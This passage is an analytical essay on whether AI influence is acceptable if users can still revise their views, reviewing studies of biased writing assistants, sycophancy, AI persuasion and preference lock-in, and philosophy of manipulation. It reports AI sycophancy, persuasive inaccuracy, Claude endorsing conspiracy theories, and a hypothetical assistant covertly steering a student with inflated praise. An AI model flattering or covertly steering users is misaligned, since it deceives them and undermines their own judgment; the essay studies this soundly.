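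Neither company presents its document as a guarantee. In the preface to the online version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match the document's ideals. Experiments are needed to test whether a chatbot actually leaves its users able to revise their views.

### Options, exit and the right questions

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats revisability as enough to make an influence acceptable. Ruan's (2026) economics paper, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, is more explicit about what else people need. It considers how to measure economic value if AI can do most intellectual work. Economists often infer what benefits people from what they choose. Ruan thinks this becomes unreliable when the system that satisfies a preference has also helped to create it. An AI system acting for someone could pursue her stated aim effectively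 while gradually reducing her ability to revise it.

Ruan therefore counts the ability to revise one's ends as one of several conditions that make an economy valuable. People also need meaningful options, an understanding of the relevant consequences, and freedom from manipulation. They must be able to refuse or leave, to help govern the systems that structure their choices, and to contest what those systems do.

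It makes sense to list options separately from the ability to revise, since the addict who never considered the available rehabilitation programs had options but lacked the ability to revise. Ruan also does not let large gains elsewhere automatically make up for the loss of basic agency, so a system that made people rich could still fail if they could no longer refuse it or reconsider using it.

The philosopher Philipp Koralus comes closer to the view that revisability is what matters. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), he asks when a view that changes under outside influence remains a person's own. He answers that people aim at judgments that would survive an appropriate range of questions, a condition he calls "erotetic equilibrium". They need not consider all these questions, but they must respond to the ones that arise. If a question helps someone reach such a judgment, she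 owns the result, whether the question occurred to her or came from a friend or an AI system.

On this account, where an influence came from does not matter in itself, but Koralus does not think that leaving people free to reconsider is enough. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry from a delivery service. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as he would after long reflection. But the service displays a large notice of what is most popular in his area, and he orders that because he is afraid of missing out. The notice may be accurate, every restaurant is still available, and he could easily change his mind. Even so, the notice has led him away from the choice he would endorse on reflection.

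Koralus concludes that an AI system must itself aim to help the user reach judgments that would survive questioning. He compares such a system to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions but does not try to win her over to the tutor's own answers. However, this requirement is in tension with his claim that a judgment is a person's own if a helpful question led her to it. Suppose a sales program asks a customer the question she needed to consider, but only because that question tends to increase sales. She may reach a judgment that would survive any further questioning. If that is enough to make the judgment hers, the program's aim doesn't matter. If the aim does matter, she needs to know something about the program as well as about her own ability to revise her judgment.

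## What experiments show about revising attitudes that AI has shaped

Experiments could show whether a customer can still revise her judgment after talking to a sales program. Researchers would have to change what people want, give them a good reason to change back, and see what they do. None of the experiments described here does all of this. Most measure people's opinions soon after an AI system has influenced them. Still, they give some evidence of how well people notice, judge and act on reasons against an attitude.

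### Writing with a biased assistant

A person is more likely to reexamine an opinion if she notices that something has pushed her towards it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether people notice when a biased AI writing assistant does this. They first asked 1,485 people to write a short essay about standardized testing in education (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favor testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote by themselves.

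Afterwards, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who had written without help. Reading the list had a smaller effect, so exposure to the arguments does not explain the whole shift. About 30% of users accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, but their opinions moved too. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had found a similar effect with 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society.

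In a second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured 1,097 people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, weeks before the participants wrote. People who used a biased assistant, this time based on GPT-4, moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while people who wrote without one did not move.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the assistant's users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Those who didn't notice this influence missed one good reason to reexamine their opinions, but they might still have noticed others, such as a new study of whether testing helps students.

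### Warnings that fail and warnings that work

The researchers expected people to resist the influence if they knew about it. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the essay and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, confirms in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

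Telling people afterwards that an assistant was biased is a weaker measure than giving them a true record of their earlier answers, the repair suggested for the choice blindness experiments. It does not tell someone that her own opinion has changed. If she is sure that the suggestions had no effect on her, their bias gives her no obvious reason to reconsider. The researchers could have provided such a record by showing each participant the rating she gave weeks earlier.

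Warnings worked better in another experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read a strong message that the model was biased against their political party. A general notice that AI models have biases, which their developers try to correct, reduced the effect less.

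One possible reason these warnings worked when the earlier ones did not is that party loyalty gives people a motive to resist. Another is that a chatbot is easier to argue with than a phrase that appears while one is typing. Transcripts partly support the first explanation, since people who received the strong warning wrote more and argued more.

However, people can become harder to influence without becoming better at noticing good reasons. The chatbot was defending an expert consensus and was instructed to be truthful, so many of its arguments were probably good. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% of those who got no warning abandoned it completely, compared with only 22.1% of those who got the strong warning. The warning may have made people resist correction as much as manipulation.

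A more useful warning would tell people how far to trust a system. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which researchers told one group how often an AI system made mistakes, another how often it was right, and a third nothing about its accuracy. Warning people about errors made them less likely to acquire the system's bias. Anthropic wants users' trust in Claude to depend on how reliable Claude is, and a warning like this comes closer to encouraging that.

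Naaman takes a different precaution, asking AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. This reflects a concern with origins, but it also helps with revision, because he can compare what he wrote with what he thinks later.

### Asking a flattering adviser about a quarrel

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. It could affect how well people judge reasons, especially reasons to think they have behaved badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every one of these posts, but the models approved of what the writer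 had done in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people talked for eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

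| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying its apparent source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI system rather than a person, but this belief made no difference to their judgments.

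Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can undermine people's "capacity for self-correction". Their experiments do not quite establish this, because they measured what people concluded after one conversation, not whether they could correct it later. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the participants who received them may have judged soundly from one-sided evidence, like the savers whose investment company filtered their news. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the other person's account of the quarrel. If the flattered group then gave similar answers to the other group, they had only been missing a reason. If they still felt more in the right, the flattery had probably also changed how they weighed reasons.

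The experiments also lacked a neutral group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologize.

People rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot with similar questions if it had been sycophantic. This matters even if a single conversation leaves someone's judgment intact, because someone who takes every quarrel to an adviser that agrees with them will have fewer opportunities to judge their own behavior.

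### Relying on answers from AI

People could also lose the ability to judge reasons by letting an AI system do it for them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research suggesting that unguided reliance on AI can reduce learning and critical thinking, but that systems which prompt people to reason for themselves can strengthen their judgment. The effect of an assistant may therefore depend more on how it helps than on how often someone uses it.

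Some experiments measure reliance by how often people change their answers when an AI system disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. After each judgement, they saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials in which the system disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed.

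These participants were able to change their answers, and taking a second opinion into account is often reasonable. But this adviser was biased, so following it could make their answers worse. How often people change their minds is therefore a poor measure of revisability.

An AI assistant's influence can continue after people stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images of tissue samples in a simulated medical task, with recommendations from a fictitious AI system that made a consistent kind of error. When they later did the task without help, they repeated the error. But they may have learned a bad rule as people do from a bad textbook, and might have dropped it at once if someone had shown them the correct answers.

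Asking people whether they feel in control is not enough to measure their ability to revise their attitudes. *JudgmentLens* (2026) describes a system that helps people understand complex legal judgments by linking AI interpretations to the original text. Its designers acknowledge that they measured users' sense of control, not their ability to detect errors, and did not systematically expose users to known mistakes. This distinction matters because, in the essay experiments, most of the people whose opinions the assistant moved felt that it had not influenced them.

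### How much persuasion lasts

An attitude that disappears overnight hardly needs revising, so it matters whether the effects of talking to AI last. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by following up some of their participants. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position, and compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a group that had no persuasive conversation.

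The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that newer systems can be more persuasive than human experts.

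Some people may have kept their new opinions because they still found the arguments good, so the part of the effect that lasted does not necessarily mean that they could not revise those opinions. If the people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had stopped believing that tax cuts pay for themselves, and still rejected the idea a year later, few would call that a loss of self-government. Others may have forgotten the arguments and kept the conclusion out of habit, but a follow-up survey records the same rating in both cases.

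The part that faded is equally hard to interpret. Some people may have thought of objections and changed their minds. Others may have returned to their earlier views as they forgot the conversation, which would not show that they could revise their opinions.

The models were 27% more persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift in attitudes of about 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. This suggests that people were responding to what looked like reasons, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

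A person in this position may have reasoned well from false information. To revise her opinion, she would have to learn which claims were false and remember that her opinion depended on them. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims in the conversations. A later study could use such records to tell people about the errors in their conversations and see whether their opinions moved back.

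### Regret in real conversations

Researchers choose the topics of these experiments, and the participants usually have little at stake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analyzed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify and summarize the conversations. When they checked the main classifier against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step on a four-step scale.

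Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values, meaning the deep principles that guide her in many situations. Transcripts seldom show these principles, so the researchers looked for the *potential* for distortion, which arises when someone hands moral judgments over to the AI system, so that its values could override hers. They rated this potential moderate if she regularly used Claude to decide what was right or wrong, for example by asking whether she was a good person. They rated it severe if she handed over moral judgment systematically, for example by declaring that she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance.

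Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for distorted value judgments. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate of moderate or severe potential to distort people's value judgments, beliefs or actions was about 8%. Users who handed over value judgments nearly always asked for Claude's verdict themselves and rarely disputed it.

The researchers then searched the flagged conversations for signs that a distortion had actually occurred:

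- **Value judgments.** They found no cases.
- **Actions.** They found signs in 0.018% of all conversations. Typically, someone had sent a message that Claude drafted to a partner or relative and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".
- **Beliefs.** They found signs in 0.048% of all conversations. Some people had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed and had acted on them. Most of these people still held the belief and expressed no regret.

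The people who regretted their messages had evidently kept some ability to notice and judge what had gone wrong, although they did so only after sending them. It is harder to tell whether the people who still believed in conspiracies had lost it, because perhaps nobody had yet given them a good reason to doubt. Sharma and colleagues warn that they could detect regret only if someone expressed it in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.

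Regret is an especially poor sign of distorted values, because someone regrets a letter when it conflicts with values she still has. If a conversation had changed those values, she might be as pleased with the result as Beth was. The researchers found no distorted value judgments, but this is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

Their definition also concerns what happens to people, not what they can still do. If a man lets Claude write to his council about a forest and signs a letter that misstates his views, the researchers would count this as disempowering even if he could have written a better letter himself. This is reasonable to measure, but even perfect data about it would not show how many users could still revise their values.

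### Tests of the models themselves

Testing how a model behaves is easier than following its users. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models in *HumanAgencyBench* on six kinds of behavior that they think support human agency, with 500 simulated requests for each. Another model scored the answers. Average scores were low: 42% for avoiding value manipulation, 40% for correcting misinformation, 39% for leaving important decisions to the user, 34% for encouraging learning, 33% for maintaining social boundaries and 24% for asking clarifying questions.

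The test of value manipulation seems the most relevant to revisability. In each request, a simulated user must choose between a very unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores well if it accepts the unusual value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers them towards the ordinary benefit. Meta's models scored highest, at 56%, and Anthropic's scored lowest, at 25%, although Anthropic's did best overall across the six behaviors.

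This test measures whether a model respects the preference someone already has. Suppose a man is about to turn down a well-paid job because the company's name is not a palindrome. A friend who asked whether he would still be happy with that choice in a year would be helping him examine his preference, but a model that asked the same question might lose points for steering him. A model that simply helped him decline the offer would score well. A test of whether models support people's ability to revise their preferences would have to reward models for raising good reasons and penalize them for pressing the user to accept a conclusion.

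Sturgeon and colleagues also tested only single replies, while much of an assistant's influence builds up over time. The newer ImpactBench partly fixes this by simulating six-turn conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used it to test ten leading models in 48,540 conversations, on 809 measures of how AI affects people's psychological, physical and social well-being. The models showed desirable behavior in 68.7% of relevant tests but avoided harmful behavior in only 53.1%. Outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. One ImpactBench measure separates guiding a student's reasoning towards a solution, which counts as beneficial, from completing the task for her without teaching.

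Other new tests concern assistants that act for people. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests whether a personal agent stays faithful to its user when it works through a platform with other aims. Across 17 openly available models, the platform's requests for data and the user's own rules about consent caused more trouble than the way the platform ranked options. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines whether users can revise a direction they gave an AI system earlier. It points out that having the final choice about using the result does not by itself give a user control over what an assistant does for her. That control affects whether she can carry out a change of mind. If a woman decides to stop saving for a house, but her assistant keeps planning her spending around buying one, her decision may have little effect.

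All these tests except *When History Overrides Intent* use simulated users or platforms. They can show that a model tends to do a student's work for her or gives in to a platform's demands, but not how months of this would affect a real person's ability to reconsider what she wants.

### The missing experiment

To measure revisability directly, researchers would need to compare people whose preference AI had shaped with people who reached the same preference without it. Suppose they recruit people who would like to support a charity but have no favorite, and offer to pay $20 a month on each person's behalf to one of two real charities. The experiment could then run as follows:

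1. The researchers randomly assign half the participants to discuss the charities with an AI assistant that favors one of them. The other half read a printed guide that favors the same charity. Both use the same accurate arguments.
2. Each participant chooses a charity, and the researchers wait a month.
3. Among those who chose the favored charity, the researchers give half of each group a good reason to reconsider, such as a reliable new study which found that its programs do little. They give the other half a weak reason, such as news that it has changed its logo.
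4. They count how many people move their donation.

The weak reason is included to detect suggestibility, as the invented results below illustrate. The last column shows the share of people who changed their attitude for the good reason minus the share who changed it for the weak one.

| Group | Moved after the good reason | Moved after the weak reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed guide | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
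| AI assistant, if preferences are equally revisable | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| AI assistant, if it entrenches preferences | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| AI assistant, if it makes people suggestible | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The last column shows that the suggestible group is much worse than the readers of the guide at telling a good reason from a bad one. If researchers looked only at responses to the good reason, the suggestible group would seem the most able to revise its preferences.

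With about 80 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point entrenchment gap in the table at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 2,100 people in each group, still far fewer in total than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

The hardest part would be making sure that the two groups had the same preference. The AI assistant would probably persuade people more strongly than the guide, and people are slower to give up strong preferences, whatever caused them. Adjusting the guide and the assistant in trial runs until they produced similar numbers of supporters, with a similar range of enthusiasm, would be better than comparing only those who ended up equally enthusiastic. Anyone whom a printed guide had made very enthusiastic might be unusually open to argument, and would then be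 more likely to change her mind again.

Small changes to the design would help identify which ability had suffered. The researchers could tell some people the good reason directly and put it in the middle of a long newsletter for others. If the AI group lagged behind only when the reason was in the newsletter, its members probably failed to notice it. The researchers could also ask everyone whether the new study was a good reason to switch. People who dismissed it would have a problem with judging reasons, while those who agreed that they ought to switch but didn't, even when it took a single click, would have a problem with acting on their judgment.

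In another version, people could consult the same assistant when they were given the reason to change their choice. They might change it when alone but keep it if the assistant explained the new study away. This would separate whether people can revise a choice from whether they are likely to do so in everyday life.

A month is also too short to reveal the effects of relying on an assistant for years. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes that evaluations follow people over time and ask whether repeated support leaves them more or less capable of acting independently. It suggests measuring, among other things, how well people perform without the assistant and whether they can apply what they learned to a new situation. Researchers could adapt these measures by having people use an assistant for everyday decisions for six months, then taking it away and testing how they respond to reasons against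 several of their preferences.

Even this would reveal little about the commitments that matter most to people. A monthly donation is closer to a lasting preference than a survey answer is, but it is a much smaller commitment than a religion, a marriage or a career. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviewed 102 papers and found that research on how AI affects people's sense of who they are is still scattered across separate fields. Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to an assistant that tries to change their faith. They could instead follow people who already discuss their faith with AI and compare them with people who discuss it only with friends. But the two groups would probably differ from the start, perhaps in how ready they were to change their minds.

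## What can be wrong with influence that leaves people able to revise

People who talked to the assistant in the charity experiment might object to what it did even if the experiment found that they could reconsider as well as people who read the guide. Being able to correct a preference does not change how they acquired it or stop a company from steering them again.

### A student whom an assistant steers towards medicine

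Ruth is eighteen, likes history and biology equally, and uses an AI assistant for her schoolwork. Her country is short of doctors, so the health ministry pays the assistant's company to interest able students in medicine. In the open version, the assistant tells Ruth about the payment, explains why medicine might suit her, and suggests that she spend a week with a local doctor. In the covert version, it never mentions the ministry. It fills her biology exercises with true and inspiring stories about doctors and praises her biology essays more warmly than her equally good history essays. In both versions, Ruth wants to be a doctor by the end of the year.

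She can still revise her plan. If she found that she hated hospitals, she would see that this counted against the plan, weigh it fairly, and give up medicine if she ought to. The company also didn't plant the standards by which she would judge the plan. A test based only on revisability therefore gives the same result for both versions, but most people would say the covert assistant had wronged her.

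### Raz and Buss on manipulation

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) offers an explanation. Raz thinks that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). He thinks autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation (Burra, *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, 2016). Ruth thinks well and can still apply for any course she likes, but she lacks independence because the company has subjected her will to its own.

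Raz holds that two people can face identical choices although only one of them has had her autonomy invaded, because someone deliberately arranged her situation while natural conditions produced the other's. He also thinks that coercion can insult a person by treating her as someone who does not govern herself, even if it does her little harm. The same seems true of manipulation. If Ruth lost interest in medicine after a month, she would have undone the effect of the company's influence, but the company would still have treated her as someone who does not govern herself.

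Sarah Buss disagrees about autonomy. In "Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons" (2005), she argues that our duty not to manipulate or deceive each other has little to do with autonomy's value. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out her main argument as follows:

1. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
2. Deception does not prevent her from making such a choice.
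3. Therefore deception does not undermine her autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

Buss also argues that a person can let others manipulate her and still be autonomous. Her main example is romantic love. People who are courting hide their worst habits and choose their moments to be charming, and few of us would want a courtship without any of this.

Martin and Strudler reply that some mistakes make a choice less one's own. Columbus thought he might reach India, but he knew he was gambling, so his error did not make the voyage any less his choice. In Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, then abandons her. Her error is not her fault, and she never agreed to the gamble she was really taking. Martin and Strudler conclude that the deeper a person's factual error about a choice,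 the less the choice expresses her autonomy, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. They add that by trusting Johannes, Cordelia gave him some control over her decision.

This explains what is wrong with the inflated praise, since Ruth trusts the assistant to tell her how good her essays are. It is harder to explain what is wrong with the stories about doctors, because they are true. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) questions the common view that manipulators must bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. Massimo Renzo thinks they exploit those capacities (as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On his account, a manipulator uses a person's own deliberation to get her to respond badly to her reasons in a way that serves his plan. If the company chose the stories to make medicine seem better than it is, it relied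 on Ruth's ability to weigh reasons.

The company might answer that biology exercises need examples, and that any example will push students in some direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to this kind of defense with the case of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival job candidate out of the door just as it closes.

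Not all deception wrongs someone. In another of Martin and Strudler's examples, a soldier returning from Iraq asks a friend to bring her husband to the airport on a false pretext, and he is delighted to find her there. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. Friends may arrange surprises for each other, but a student who asks for comments on an essay expects honest ones.

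Buss is right that Ruth still makes a choice, and may be right that the choice is autonomous. But Buss's argument does not show that influence is acceptable whenever people can still revise their preferences, because she allows that deception can be wrong for some other reason. Raz and Buss can both say that the company wronged Ruth while leaving her able to choose and reconsider. They disagree about whether it violated her autonomy.

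### A company that could steer its users but does not

Even if the company turned down the ministry's money and gave Ruth balanced advice, it could still change the assistant's instructions overnight without any user finding out. Philip Pettit, who defends a "republican" theory of freedom, thinks such power can make someone unfree even if nobody uses it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a definition under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in certain of the other's choices "with impunity and at will".

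Pettit develops the point in *The instability of freedom as noninterference*, starting from Isaiah Berlin's criticism of Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that a person is free in a choice if the option she prefers is open to her. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free just by learning to prefer his cell, so he held that every option must be open, including those the person does not want. Pettit argues that Berlin's view has a similar flaw. If freedom requires only that nobody blocks an option, a person could become free by charming those with the power to block her options into leaving them open. Pettit concludes that a person is free only if nobody has that power.

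Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, takes a similar view of autonomy, which he defines as resistance to subjection to other people's wills. On this account, a person who is easy to manipulate is not autonomous, even if nobody ever tries to manipulate her. But Garnett also counts the capacity for critical reflection among the traits that make people hard to subject, which suggests a reply on behalf of revisability. If Ruth would soon recognize the company's influence and reject it, the company cannot steer her at will, so her ability to revise reduces its power over her.

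The reply is correct but incomplete. Ruth's ability to revise her preferences lets her correct the results of steering one preference at a time, but it does not stop the company from trying again. A history teacher could also manipulate her, but a colleague might notice, and the teacher could lose her job. To hold the company accountable in a similar way, Ruth would need protections outside her own mind, such as auditors who can inspect the assistant's instructions and penalties for secretly changing them.

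Some liberals doubt that unused power makes anyone unfree. Jonah Goldwater argues that Pettit's supposed examples of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. If he is right, we should ask what the company is already doing, such as recording which kinds of flattery work on Ruth, before we call her unfree. But the danger that the company could exploit what it knows about her is enough to justify checks on it, whether or not that danger is itself a loss of freedom.

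### Years that revision does not return

Suppose the convert's brother joined the church at nineteen and could always have examined his faith but never did. At forty he hears a good argument against it, thinks for a month, and leaves. His ability to revise worked perfectly, but by then he had spent twenty-one years in the church.

Raz's theory explains why the ability to revise does not make up for this. As Burra reports, Raz distinguishes autonomy as a capacity from autonomy as an achievement, a life that a person has partly made for herself. He thinks the capacity is valuable only because exercising it is valuable. An autonomous life is marked by what it is, but also by how it became that way and by "what it might have been." The brother had the capacity throughout, but for twenty-one years he did not use it on the commitment that shaped his life.

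How many years someone loses depends partly on how often good reasons to reconsider reach them. If the chance that a decisive reason arrives in any given year is *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* years. That is five years for a person with a 20% chance each year and twenty for someone with a 5% chance, even if both would respond to the reason equally well. Some options also disappear in the meantime. Ruth could still study history at thirty, but a student whom an assistant had steered away from ballet could hardly start a dance career at that age.

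The best reply to this objection is that any mistaken preference can waste years, including one that nobody else caused. If a friend sincerely recommends a career that turns out badly, we do not usually think the friend has wronged us. The same seems true of the open version of Ruth's case. If she regrets medicine at thirty, she may be disappointed in the advice, but she has no grievance unless the assistant was careless. In the covert version, the lost years make an existing wrong more serious. They also give developers a reason to take more care with preferences that people are slow to recognize as mistaken, even if people could then revise them easily.

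### When a whole population wants the same thing

Influence can also do damage that no individual would notice in her own life. Suppose 1,000 students use Ruth's assistant. Without its influence, 100 would have chosen medicine and the rest would have spread across thirty other subjects. With it, 400 choose medicine. All 400 could still change their minds, but there will be fewer archaeologists and translators for younger students to meet. If fewer people try the unusual lives that Mill defended, everyone else has less evidence that might lead them to reconsider their own choices.

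*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI could narrow what a population believes and values through a feedback loop. AI systems learn opinions from people, repeat them to people, and then learn from the opinions they have influenced. This could lead to "lock-in", the paper's term for a state in which some ideas have become so dominant and persistent that the alternatives shrink or vanish.

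Their mathematical model has N members, one of which is an AI system while the rest are people. They are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round:

1. Each person makes her own slightly inaccurate measurement.
2. She combines her measurements with the AI system's latest estimate, to which she gives a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 would mean that she trusts the system's estimate as much as her own.
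3. The AI system updates its estimate from what all the people now believe, giving each person a weight of λ₁.

The people treat the system's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The system then learns the result and passes it back to them, and they count it again.

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate approaches the truth if the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, and that the probability of this is zero if the product is greater than 1. In their numerical simulations of the second case, the group became confident of a false answer. With 100 people and one AI system, the product exceeds 1 when the weights in both directions are just above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Larger groups are not necessarily at greater risk, because people tend to trust each source less as the group grows.

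Everyone in this model keeps gathering evidence and updating her beliefs. Above the threshold, however, confidence from the loop grows exponentially while confidence from new measurements grows only steadily, so new evidence counts for less and less. In the early rounds, a person might still correct her estimate if someone explained the double counting, but much later no realistic amount of new measurement would change it. A population can therefore lose variety while its members are still able to revise their beliefs, and then gradually lose that ability too.

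The researchers also used a small language model to simulate 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", simulated by the same model, which summarized the whole group's opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the process can work with opinions expressed in words, but the researchers had instructed the simulated people to consult the authority and told them how much to trust it.

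For evidence about real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They scored how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on ideas about morality, politics and religion. A score of 1 means that the ideas are all unrelated, and 0 that they are identical. The results were mixed:

- **Trend over the year.** Variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo.
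- **New versions of the models.** The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version, as the hypothesis predicts if newer versions have learned from more recent human data.
- **The most active 1% of users.** All six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed (p = 0.07).

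Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence, because something else may have changed at the same time as the versions. People might also write to a chatbot about a narrower range of moral questions even if the lives they want are as varied as ever. The model concerns a quantity with a true value, but there may be no true value for how much Ruth should prefer medicine to history. The study therefore gives a clear account of how AI could narrow a population's preferences, but only weak evidence that it has.

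One reply to the objection itself is that convergence is not always a loss. Nearly everyone now rejects slavery, and we would not be better off if opinions on it were more varied. If 400 students had separately discovered that they loved medicine, their agreement would be some evidence that it is a good career. The feedback loop is troubling because it produces agreement that looks independent but mostly isn't. Ruth might reasonably be reassured to learn that hundreds of other students had made the same choice, even though their choices, like hers, came from one assistant.

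### What people ask of AI

Whether influence is objectionable may also depend on whether people accept it. On Garnett's account, a person is not subject to a foreign will if she would endorse the influence knowing its purpose, provided that earlier subjection did not produce her endorsement. If someone hires a hypnotist to help them stop smoking, and the hypnotist also implants a desire to buy her book, only the influence toward buying the book is foreign.

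Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, provide some evidence about what users would endorse. They analyzed answers to PRISM, an existing survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences what they did and did not want. One researcher read every answer and recorded which values it supported or opposed.

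Influence was the trait people most often opposed. The researchers counted 265 people (18%) against it, 12 in favor, and five with mixed or unclear views. Opponents gave two main reasons. Some wanted to keep control and asked AI to "leave the decision to the human". Others worried about bias, which they blamed on designers, companies, governments or religious bodies.

The 18% figure includes people who asked only for unbiased answers, and some of them might not mind an assistant that openly argued for something. The coding also required some judgment. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the question didn't mention influence, so people who said nothing about it did not necessarily approve of it.

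Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's results do not show whether the opponents would accept influence that they could later undo. But someone who wants to make her own decision has a complaint as soon as an assistant secretly makes it for her. Even if most people do not object, they cannot consent for her, so a developer who wants users' endorsement has to ask each of them.

### Acceptable influence that people cannot undo

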